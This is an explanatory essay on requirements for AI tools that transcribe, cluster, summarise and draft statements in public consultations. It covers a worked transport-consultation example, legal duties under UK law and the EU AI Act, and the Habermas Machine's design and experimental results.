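# Design requirements for AI advisory tools in collective decisions

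## What AI tools do in group decisions

AI advisory tools for collective decisions help a group find out what its members think and what they could agree on. Ministries, city councils, citizens' assemblies (panels of residents chosen by lot) and voluntary associations use them to transcribe speech, sort comments into themes, draft summaries and propose statements that the group might endorse. Many newer tools run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools' output should inform decisions that people make.

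A collective decision is a choice that a group makes together and that applies to all its members, including those who wanted something else. The deciding body is the people with the formal power to make that choice. They may be the participants themselves, as when a housing cooperative votes on its budget, or other people, as when residents comment on a transport plan and councillors adopt it.

### Counting, talking and the problem of size

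A group can reach such a decision by aggregation or deliberation. In aggregation, a rule, usually majority vote, turns members' preferences into a result. In deliberation, members exchange reasons, knowing that some may change their minds. Suppose 200 residents vote on a new bus lane and it passes by 110 to 90. The vote is quick and gives everyone the same weight, but it doesn't show why people objected. An afternoon of discussion might have revealed that 40 of the 90 objected only because delivery vans would have nowhere to stop, which a loading bay would have fixed.

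Deliberative democrats hold that a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, traces the school to Jürgen Habermas, James Fishkin and John Dryzek and lists its requirements: relevant information, roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, an orientation to the common good, and an outcome that people can trace back to the discussion. Most procedures combine deliberation with counting preferences, since a discussion still has to end in a decision. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise write that good decisions need public debate as well as the counting of preferences.

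Discussion is harder to scale than vote counting. If 200 residents each speak for three minutes, the meeting lasts ten hours, with no time for replies. Organisers therefore split people into small groups. The research behind the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* puts a workable facilitated group at 6 to 12 people, or 6 to 8 for deliberation, so 200 residents would need 25 to 33 tables to deliberate. (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy democracies.) Each table needs a facilitator, and afterwards somebody has to merge about 30 sets of notes. Written consultations don't require meetings, but somebody still has to read the responses. France's national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, gathered 1.9 million submissions through an online platform, and a British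 government consultation that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months.

Fishkin, a political scientist, calls the underlying difficulty the "trilemma" of democratic reform. Political equality means that each voice counts the same, participation means that as many people as possible take part, and deliberation means that they think the issue through together. Familiar institutions tend to secure two of these at the expense of the third. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, but many voters never discuss the question with anyone who disagrees. An open online forum lets many people take part and debate, but those with spare time and confidence dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a small random sample equal time and good information, but nobody else takes part.

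Fishkin does not treat this as proof of impossibility. He argues that only a lack of political will stands in the way of the remedy he set out in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018), though he concedes that it is elaborate and expensive. AI tools could lower the cost by doing the transcribing, sorting and drafting, so that more people can take part in something closer to a discussion. How close is debatable, because reading a good summary of what 199 other people think is not the same as talking to them.

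### One contribution on its way to a decision

The following case is invented and adapts a hypothetical example that Zaghouani (2026) uses in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* to illustrate a proposed design. A city consults 200 residents on urban transport, and software sorts their submissions into five themes. One theme holds 12 people (6 per cent) who argue for disability access. The other 188 write about fares, bus frequency, cycle lanes and parking. One of the 12, a woman who uses a wheelchair, leaves a voice message saying that most buses on her route have no working ramp and that she wants the city to buy only vehicles she can board unaided. Her message is a contribution, which means anything one participant submits, whether an opinion, reason, experience, piece of evidence or criticism.

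The city first collects contributions, which may include web forms, comments pinned to a map, phone messages and recordings of table discussions. A chatbot may explain the plan or help people word their views, and a moderation filter may remove spam and abuse. In Zaghouani's design, the software also stores every contribution with a time stamp and a participant identifier. Without that record, nobody can later connect a sentence in the final report with the woman's message. A contribution that the filter wrongly discards is missing from every later step, so Zaghouani wants participants to know the filtering criteria and be able to appeal.

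Because she spoke her message, a speech-to-text program now transcribes it. If she had spoken another language, a translation program would then translate it. Both uses are several years old. In 2019 the Swiss city of Lugano used an IBM tool to collect and transcribe about 2,500 spoken statements on self-driving vehicles. The European Commission let people contribute to its Conference on the Future of Europe in all 24 official languages of the Union. The other programs work from the transcript, so if it has "lamp" where she said "ramp", they will work from the error too, and only someone who checks the recording will find it.

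Next the software sorts the texts into themes. It converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups similar texts into clusters. Zaghouani recommends a method that keeps merging the most similar clusters until only one remains. The result is a tree, and a statistical measure of how well the clusters separate helps to decide at what height to cut it. That height determines whether a minority reaches the next step as a group. A low cut keeps the 12 as a theme of their own, but a high cut may merge them into a theme like "service quality", and a reader of the list would not know that they had taken part. Weinberg has a similar made-up case, in which 200 of 10,000 comments concern the effect of a transit plan on one immigrant neighbourhood and a summarising tool files them under "community impact".

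A language model then drafts a synthesis, a text that states the overall meaning of a set of contributions. It may be a summary of what people said or a proposed statement for them to sign. Systems such as the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground, specialise in proposed statements. In Zaghouani's example, the draft has a clause that mentions "inclusive design" but does not address wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the core of the 12 people's argument. The clause may be accurate, but it omits the woman's request.

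The residents now discuss the draft. Software can help here too. In 2021, a program called Alice divided speaking time among 514 Chileans who debated pensions and healthcare online for three days. But people mostly discuss what is in the draft, so if it omits ramps, somebody has to notice and object. If there are 30 tables and only 12 residents who care most about ramps, at least 18 tables will have none of those residents.

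Finally, the deciding body adopts, amends or rejects the plan. The AI should have no part in this decision; the OECD describes AI as a support for practitioners and participants, not a replacement for them. Still, the councillors have probably read a few pages of synthesis rather than 200 contributions, so they cannot see what each earlier step left out. They may also ignore the whole exercise. In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and the OECD finds agreement in the literature that AI tools cannot fix this disconnect between participation and policy.

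### How the software summarises and how it maps opinion

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. To get a summary, the operator gives the model the contributions and a request, and the model writes one fragment at a time, each based on the input and what it has already written. The model does not necessarily go through the contributions one by one, and it does not by itself record which contribution led to which phrase. When the material is too long for a single input, the operator can have the model summarize it in batches and then summarize those summaries, but a point can be lost at either stage. Weinberg writes that such tools tend to lose uncommon views, smooth over disagreement and sometimes produce plausible accounts that do not match what participants said. He does not give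 rates for these tendencies, which presumably vary with the model, the instruction and the material.

Polis, an open-source platform, can map a group's opinions without writing a summary. Participants see short statements, agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements for others to vote on. The votes form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike appear close together, and then divides the map into groups of neighbours. Organisers can see which statements split the groups and which they all agree on. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a system in which AI agents take part on people's behalf, compares the main designs. A citizens' assembly takes in speech and written submissions and produces a report, Polis takes in votes and produces a map, and the Habermas Machine takes in written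 opinions and produces a consensus statement.

Polis groups people by their votes, while the software in the transport case groups texts by topic, so the 12 would fare differently under each. On Polis, they might vote much like their neighbours on fares and parking and never appear on the map as a group. But a statement such as "every new bus should have a working ramp" could win agreement in every group. Polis would then show it as common ground, which would probably make it more prominent than a small theme in a list of topics. The map doesn't show why people voted as they did, but Polis can involve many people. More than 18,000 took part when Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, ran a national consultation on it in 2024. In 2022, about 6,000 people joined an online discussion of the first draft recommendations of Austria's climate assembly. The discussion connected a small deliberating body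 with a wider public.

### How widely public bodies use these tools

Most of the real cases above come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), an OECD study done jointly with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The study sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine types of use. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's short 2026 policy brief of the same title gives the number of cases of each type.

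| Type of use | What the tools do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Analyse, cluster and summarise large amounts of text | 15 |
| Virtual assistance | Answer questions about the issue or the process | 9 |
| Translation | Let people read and contribute in their own language | 8 |
| Transcription | Turn speech into text and text into speech | 2 to 4 |
| Facilitation | Structure live discussion and look for common ground | 2 to 4 |
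| Moderation | Filter out spam, abuse and coordinated manipulation | 2 to 4 |
| Simulation | Picture the results of a policy, such as a redesigned street | 2 to 4 |
| Participation architecture | Provide whole platforms for constructive debate, such as Polis | 2 to 4 |
| Information development | Draft and adapt explanatory material | 2 to 4 |

Sense-making, which covers the sorting into themes and much of the drafting, is clearly the largest category. The counts add up to 50, so each case seems to be counted under only one heading, although the OECD acknowledges that many tools do several jobs at once. Probably more than 15 tools therefore summarise something.

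The study cannot show what share of consultations use AI, because its cases come from desk research, which finds only what has been published, and the OECD warns that the findings do not generalise. They do give a rough picture of adoption. According to the OECD, most of it is ad hoc or in pilots, and local governments lead it, while a growing number of national governments are developing coordinated strategies or tools. Britain, for example, is testing a program called Consult on its own consultations. Officials often report that the tools save time. In the English city of Cambridge, the council's consultation team estimated that an AI tool had halved the work of analysing written comments on a design code in 2024. The estimate does not measure whether residents would have thought the analysis represented their views.

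Zaghouani lists eight requirements for such a tool, including scalability and resistance to manipulation, without ranking them. Three bear directly on what happened to the woman's message. The tool must be inspectable, meaning that participants, the deciding body and outsiders can check how an output was produced. Where people disagree, it should offer several syntheses, each representing a different part of the group. Its output must also remain advisory, so that the deciding body weighs it as one input among others and can reject it without any special burden.

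## Deciding what the tool may do and writing testable requirements

A public body that commissions an AI tool first has to choose which tasks to give it, because some tasks give the software far more influence over the decision than others. For example, a program that ranks three bus plans can determine which plan the councillors discuss, while a speech-recognition error damages one resident's contribution.

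### Six tasks, from transcribing to standing in

The tool's tasks can include transcribing, sorting, summarising, proposing options, ranking them, and standing in for absent participants. This order is a rough judgement of how far each task can shift the outcome, and doesn't reflect how often each goes wrong. An early error, such as transcribing "ramp" as "lamp", can carry through every later step.

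Transcription and translation are the easiest tasks to justify. People who would not write, or who speak another language, can take part, and anyone can check the result against the recording. But *AI for public participation* (2024), a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns that machine translation works poorly for minority languages and for words that marginalised groups have reclaimed. A city can reduce the risk of errors by keeping the recordings and letting speakers correct the text.

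Sorting material into themes saves a great deal of reading, and organisers can treat the themes as provisional. However, software that looks for patterns and averages may lose unusual views, which ECNL calls a "drowning effect". Letting readers regroup the material themselves is a partial remedy. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes BCause, a discussion platform where users can set the number of clusters from two to eight. A councillor who suspects that a broad theme hides a smaller one, such as disability access, can then look for it.

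Summarising has more influence because most readers will use the summary instead of the material. It is useful because no councillor will read thousands of responses. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which model-written summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the input. Human analysts leave things out too, so a fair test compares the tool's summary with the one the city would otherwise get.

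A tool that proposes statements does more than report what people said. Its drafts can help a group that is stuck, and participants often like them. Zaghouani reports that more than 56 per cent of participants in the Habermas Machine studies preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's. But Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have already expressed from AI that generates a consensus statement, and they think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, since they cite the Habermas Machine, which writes its own statements, as an example of AI that identifies areas of agreement.

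Ranking helps when there are more options than a group can discuss. The trouble is that any ranking needs a rule for trading one good against another. Zaghouani proposes such a rule for choosing among draft statements:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is the predicted support for a draft, coverage measures how well the draft represents all the themes, diversity measures how well it represents minority themes, and erasure measures how much important criticism it leaves out. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. Suppose draft A scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 on the four measures, and draft B, which mentions ramps, scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, A wins by 0.64 to 0.63. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, B wins by 0.56 to 0.48. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes part of the decision. Zaghouani wants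 facilitators and participants' representatives to agree beforehand, in a signed document, on limits for the weights.

People can also do the ranking themselves. In a New Jersey project that ECNL describes, automated web research found 200 issues that generative AI might raise for the state's workforce. Workers then chose between pairs of statements, and their choices produced the ranking, although the software still influenced which statements they could choose from.

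### Agents that speak for absent people

The most contested task is speaking for people who are absent. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. The researchers argue that agents could let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time for, including those that are technical or involve confidential information.

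In the main study, 746 Americans each went through three procedures, in random order, for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant debated directly with four agents playing invented people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and joined the debate on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representing agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the first two procedures about equally fair.

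Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire participants completed after each procedure. Participants' side-by-side comparison at the end implies about 58 per cent, and their ratings during the procedures imply about 40 per cent. More importantly, no participant deliberated with another person. When the researchers asked how agents would compare with a discussion among people, opinion was evenly split.

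In a separate experiment that bears more directly on public decisions, researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people and measured how close each final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity score is 80 out of 100. Simulated people got closer to their preferred budget when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if they were built on one particular model.

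In the transport case, parking campaigners could tell their agents to write at length and concede nothing, while the agent for the woman who uses a wheelchair politely gives way. The city could cap message length, rotate the speaking order and use one model for everybody, but stubbornness is harder to regulate. Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier round of 1,000 discussions about written policies, agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets.

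ECNL calls it dangerous to use "digital twins" to make up for missing groups, because synthetic data would not accurately capture what people think and the practice raises questions of dignity. This objection is weaker for an agent based on an interview with a real person, but the accuracy of any simulation needs separate testing. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input and advise against replacing it. None of their reasons for using agents applies to the transport consultation. The 200 residents have already contributed, the subject is not secret, and the woman knows more about the ramps on her route than an agent would. The city has good reason to let software transcribe, sort and draft, and to have people do the ranking and speak for others.

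### Three lists of requirements

Once the body has chosen the tool's tasks, it needs requirements for them. Several groups have published lists of requirements, which differ partly because the groups started from different kinds of evidence. Zaghouani derives eight requirements from research and from criticism of existing systems.

| Requirement | What the tool must do | Zaghouani's grounds |
|---|---|---|
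| Scalability | Serve hundreds or thousands of people with a limited number of facilitators | Deliberative polls usually involve 200 to 500 people |
| Diversity retention | Treat minority views as main elements, not footnotes | Research on collective intelligence warns that AI can make views more uniform |
| Contestability | Let people challenge how the text represents them | Deliberation requires that people keep control of their own voice |
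| Provenance | Link phrases to the contributions behind them | Critics say opacity depoliticises decisions, and automated evaluators miss errors that humans detect |
| Reframing support | Bring out conflicts of values beneath a compromise | Structured disagreement improved performance in an experiment |
| Human primacy | Require explicit human approval, with a right of veto | Critics fear that optimised text will replace political choice |
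| Robustness | Resist manipulation and false attribution | Attacks have defeated systems that attribute text to authors |
| Governance fit | Keep records that an auditor can check | Engineers can define safety properties that are verifiable from logs |

Some of this evidence comes from fields far from collective decisions. The study behind the point about automated evaluators, for example, concerned answers to mental health questions. Zaghouani says that the paper offers a framework and no results from an implementation. The list of eight requirements is useful because it is precise, but nobody has shown that a tool meeting all of them would produce better or more accepted decisions. Zaghouani also leaves open whether showing people the sources of a text increases or erodes their trust.

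Enríquez and colleagues draw on democratic theory to propose four principles. A tool should preserve people's agency, which rules out manipulation and hidden limits on their choices. It should encourage mutual respect without suppressing disagreement. It should give everyone an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard. Finally, it should augment active citizenship by helping people reason without doing the reasoning for them. They cite experiments in which parts of such systems worked, but acknowledge that these results do not show that the systems would work reliably in ordinary use.

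They claim that the four principles are both necessary and sufficient for AI that supports democracy. They leave out transparency because, they argue, a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still undermine deliberation. That is a good reason not to rely on transparency alone. But a city that cannot see how a summary was produced has no practical way to check whether the summary respected anyone's agency, so a buyer needs transparency even if, in theory, it follows from something else.

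De Liddo and colleagues used co-design, in which future users help decide what a system should do. They held five two-hour online workshops with 35 people from advocacy groups, NGOs and other civic organisations, and identified four recurring difficulties: including everyone, reaching a shared understanding, making the process and its results clear, and connecting the tool to other systems at scale. The team wrote 12 scenarios of how people might use a platform, and technical experts and users then revised them. The team drew 121 requirements from the scenarios and merged them into 36.

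The 36 requirements show what practitioners want, such as a summary generator that keeps links to its sources and reports on a discussion's influence on formal decisions. Zaghouani's eight requirements do not include that kind of follow-up, although many people doubt that consultation changes anything. None of the 36 gives participants a right to challenge how a summary represents them. Perhaps this did not occur to people who run participation processes, because they are less likely to be misrepresented in a summary. The transport city could avoid that gap by including some of the 12, or a local disability organisation, in its workshops. People Powered's *Recommendations for AI and platforms implementing AI* similarly argues that people with different experience may notice a problem that a product's expert developers miss.

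The lists also conflict with each other. One item from the co-design exercise is a program that turns issues into proposals and writes a convincing pitch for policy change. Another predicts whether a group will accept something. Both are hard to reconcile with the augmentation principle, and the pitch could also breach the agency principle. The same list includes user profiles and the identification of influential participants, while ECNL points out that political opinions are sensitive data. Provenance also creates some conflict, because detailed attribution may make people less candid, as Zaghouani accepts.

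Zaghouani's list includes both scale and human control, which conflict. He estimates that facilitators would need 30 minutes to review the output for 500 participants and at least 24 hours for 50,000. That is 3.6 seconds per participant in the first case and possibly as little as 1.7 in the second. At either speed, reviewers can check the synthesis but cannot read what people wrote. A buyer who requires both scale and human control should therefore specify which material a person must read.

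### What the law already requires

The law sets some requirements. In the United Kingdom, public bodies' consultations must satisfy the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). They apply even when the body had no duty to consult.

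Councillors can give consultation responses conscientious consideration without each reading every one. In a 2005 case about herbal medicines, brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on what officials tell them, provided they learn enough not to overlook anything the law requires them to weigh. By the same reasoning, an AI summary is probably acceptable in principle, and the main legal danger is that it omits something important. If the transport city were in England, the missing ramps would also matter because the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to advance equality of opportunity for disabled people.

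The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. The closest entry on its high-risk list, point 8(b) of Annex III, covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Recital 62* page explains that the purpose is to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference. A consultation on buses is neither an election nor a referendum, so a tool that sorts and summarises the responses appears to fall outside the entry. ECNL reached the same conclusion about participation platforms in general. The European Partnership for Democracy (2026) considers the entry too weak because hardly any AI application will qualify.

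The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples but does not mention public consultations. Its category includes tools that match voters with parties but excludes tools that research agencies use to analyse and present information neutrally. A tool's classification can change with its use. If the city put its transport plan to a referendum and gave voters an AI adviser intended to win their support, the adviser would fall into this category. A different category covers systems that assess eligibility for benefits, so the city should not casually reuse its consultation software to decide who qualifies for subsidised taxis.

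The European Commission's examples for courts do not bind a consultation, but they are a useful guide. Plain transcription of hearings is not high-risk, but a system that selects the key arguments from the transcripts may be, and a program that drafts judgments is. Article 6(3) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing a decision, if they meet conditions such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The Commission adds that when several functions work together, the assessment must cover the combination. A city should judge its tool the same way, since a supplier could describe transcription, sorting and drafting as three harmless modules when together they determine what councillors read.

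High-risk status matters here mainly because of Article 14, on human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard its output and stop it. Consultation tools outside the high-risk category do not have to meet Article 14, so a city that wants these safeguards must write them into the contract.

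The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft that month, according to another law firm, Paul Weiss, so a body with a borderline case should check for a final version.

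Other duties already apply. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency rules in Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. These rules require that people can tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. A body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A published synthesis would probably count as such a text. ECNL writes that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to explain why they removed a contribution and to offer an internal appeal. The resident whose message a spam filter wrongly discards could use both the explanation and the appeal.

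### From a slogan to a requirement

The published lists and the law still give a buyer phrases such as "the summary must be inspectable", which a supplier could claim to meet in several ways. People Powered, for example, suggests showing users a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. That text may not match how the model produced the summary, and it might not help a reader find the woman's message about ramps.

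A testable requirement has five parts: a claim, a measure, a threshold, someone who checks, and a consequence of failure. The example below shows how one might read for the transport case. Its figures are invented starting points, which the city should adjust after a trial.

| Part | "The summary must be inspectable" |
|---|---|
| Claim | From any sentence about residents' views, a reader can open the contributions behind it. Any resident can look up their own contribution and see which sentences draw on it, or that none does. |
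| Measure | The share of sentences with a link to a contribution that really supports them, and the share of look-ups that give the right answer. |
| Threshold | At least 95 per cent of sentences, including every sentence that is the only one on its theme. All look-ups for the 12 access contributions, and 95 per cent for a random sample of 40 others. |
| Who checks | Two people independent of the supplier and the project team, one of them from a disability organisation. |
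| On failure | The summary does not go to councillors. Staff correct it and the checkers repeat the test. After a second failure, councillors receive a summary that a person has written, together with all 200 contributions. |

The claim covers the connection between the text and its sources in both directions, because the woman wants to know what became of her message and a councillor wants to know where a sentence came from. It does not cover the inner workings of the model, which nobody at the city could examine.

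The measure has to detect the failure that worries the city, which plausible measures sometimes miss. To monitor diversity, Zaghouani suggests calculating the entropy of the themes, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of contributions in theme k. Entropy is highest when all themes are the same size. Suppose the 12 contributions about access form one theme and the other 188 fall into four themes of 47. H is then about 1.53 (using natural logarithms), or 95 per cent of the maximum for five themes. If the software spreads the 12 evenly among the other four themes, each has 50 contributions. H falls to 1.39, but that is 100 per cent of the maximum for four themes. A dashboard showing only the percentage would therefore show an improvement even though the access theme had disappeared. Zaghouani acknowledges that balanced themes do not guarantee diversity and adds other measures, but a city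 whose contract included only this one would miss the problem.

For similar reasons, the threshold uses more than an average. In a summary of 40 sentences, a 95 per cent threshold permits two failures, and one of them could be the only sentence on disability access. A random check of 20 of the 200 contributions would have a 27 per cent chance of including none of the 12, so the checkers check all 12.

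Zaghouani proposes that every clause must have at least one source to which the system assigns a confidence above 0.5. Software can check this automatically, which makes it an easy first filter, but the system is scoring its own links. He recommends calibrating these scores against human judgements and using human raters to assess whether a text represents people fairly. The city's two checkers should work separately before they compare results. If they often disagree about whether a contribution supports a sentence, the instructions are too vague and the percentages mean little.

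A summary that passes may still represent a group poorly. The clause about "inclusive design" could link correctly to the 12 contributions, and a lenient checker might accept them as support, even though the clause leaves out their request for accessible vehicles. A councillor who opened the links could see the omission, but the links wouldn't correct it. The city needs a separate requirement for how well the text represents each group, with its own measure and threshold.

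The requirements should specify just as carefully what happens if a summary fails, because a deadline will tempt everyone to accept it anyway. With 200 contributions, having someone read them all instead is a realistic fallback. At two minutes each, one person would finish in less than seven hours. A national consultation with 30,000 responses would take 1,000 hours at the same pace, so its organisers would have to book analysts in advance or allow for a later decision.

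## Drafting one statement for the whole group

A tool that proposes statements can aim for a single text that the whole group will accept. The Habermas Machine is the most studied tool of this kind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, explain how they built it and report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after Jürgen Habermas because they read him as claiming that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

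The machine acts as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who consults each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept. Participants see only the statements the machine writes for the group, and never talk to each other or read each other's opinions.

### From private opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion was 65 words long. A language model used all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements, though this number can be changed. A smaller model then predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

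The machine repeated this several times and gave the participants the winning statement from each simulated election. They ranked these statements themselves, and the Schulze method determined the group's favourite. Each participant then wrote a private critique of it. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the favourite to write new candidates, and selected among them as before. Participants ranked the revised statements and chose between the best of them and the earlier favourite. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

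The model that predicts rankings learned from the rankings of earlier participants. Whenever someone had placed one statement above another, the team treated that as a choice between the two, and they trained the model to give statements scores that made such choices likely. They used a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers statement i to statement j is

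P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two statements' scores for that person. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if they are equal, it is 50 per cent. For a new participant, the model scores each candidate in the light of what that participant wrote, and the scores give the ranking. The prediction therefore depends on about 65 words and, in the second round, a critique.

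The team removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement. A supplier that only asks a chatbot for a consensus statement omits the election, so the results below would not apply to its product.

### An election with three voters

Suppose three residents in the transport case use the machine: the woman who uses a wheelchair, a commuter who wants more frequent buses, and a shopkeeper who worries about parking. To keep the example small, the machine writes only three candidates.

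- Broad draft: buses should run more often, and the city should make transport inclusive for everyone.
- Ramp draft: every new bus must have a ramp that passengers can use unaided, even if the cost delays extra services.
- Parking draft: buses should run more often, and the city should keep all the parking near the shops.

The model predicts these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
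| Wheelchair user | Ramp | Broad | Parking |
| Commuter | Broad | Parking | Ramp |
| Shopkeeper | Parking | Broad | Ramp |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Schulze method starts by comparing the drafts in pairs. The broad draft beats the ramp draft by two to one, because the commuter and the shopkeeper both rank it higher. It also beats the parking draft by two to one, because the wheelchair user and the commuter prefer it. A draft that beats every other draft wins, so the group receives the broad draft.

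Each losing draft contained a specific proposal that one resident wanted, while the winner contains the word "inclusive", which commits the city to nothing. The woman could point this out in her critique, and a revised draft might then combine more frequent buses with ramps. But she has to notice what is missing without seeing the ramp draft, because the machine shows only the winners of its simulated elections.

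Pairwise comparison doesn't always produce a clear winner. Suppose the shopkeeper would rank the ramp draft second because his father uses a wheelchair, but he wrote only about parking, so the model had no basis for predicting this. With his true ranking, the ramp draft beats the broad draft, the broad draft beats the parking draft, and the parking draft beats the ramp draft, each by two to one. The model's wrong prediction of his ranking hid this three-way tie.

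In larger groups, the Schulze method can usually resolve such circles by using the sizes of the majorities. Suppose that among seven residents the ramp draft beats the broad draft by 5 to 2, the broad draft beats the parking draft by 5 to 2, and the parking draft beats the ramp draft by 4 to 3. The method compares chains of wins, and each chain is only as strong as its smallest winning vote. The ramp draft has a chain to the parking draft, through the broad draft, with a strength of 5. The parking draft's win over the ramp draft has a strength of only 4, so the ramp draft finishes ahead. The ramp draft also finishes ahead of the broad draft, with a strength of 5 against 4, so it wins.

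The team chose the Schulze method because near-identical candidates do not split the vote under it, which matters when one model writes 16 versions of a text. Suppose 110 of 200 residents prefer the broad draft and 90 prefer the ramp draft. If the model writes the broad draft twice in slightly different words, a count of first choices could split its supporters 55 to 55, and the ramp draft would win with 90. Under the Schulze method, each version of the broad draft still beats the ramp draft by 110 to 90. But no voting rule can select a draft that the model never wrote, and the designers prevented only exact duplicates. They did nothing to make the candidates cover different views.

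### How people responded to the statements

Each comparison involved only some of the 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 439 people for 75 groups of up to six, and chose one member of each group at random as the mediator. These mediators were ordinary participants with some training in how to write group statements. They earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's, and these bonuses could total about half of their basic pay. The other members compared one statement from each source, without a round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

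The machine therefore did somewhat better than a motivated amateur, and took seconds rather than minutes. The experiment does not show how it would compare with a professional mediator, who would normally also talk to the participants. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get higher ratings. But its lead in endorsement (how strongly participants agreed with a statement) remained after the team adjusted for length.

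A further 155 people who had not taken part judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The result closest to a fairness advantage is that the machine's statements seemed less like their author's personal opinion. For a city worried about the 12 residents who argue for disability access, the lack of a reliable improvement in fairness or minority inclusion matters more than the gain in clarity.

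Critiques improved the statements. In three experiments with 1,692 people altogether, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. This might have been only because the revised statement came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the team had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

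### Whether groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking participants before and after the discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Their index is the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Across the three main experiments, the average rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

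To test whether reading other people's views could have produced this change without mediation, the team had 372 people rate each other's written opinions instead of the machine's statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, which is good evidence that the statements had an effect that the raw opinions did not. But the people in the comparison groups never spoke to each other, so the experiment cannot show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. The effect also may not be specific to AI. Opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that private mediation itself may be responsible.

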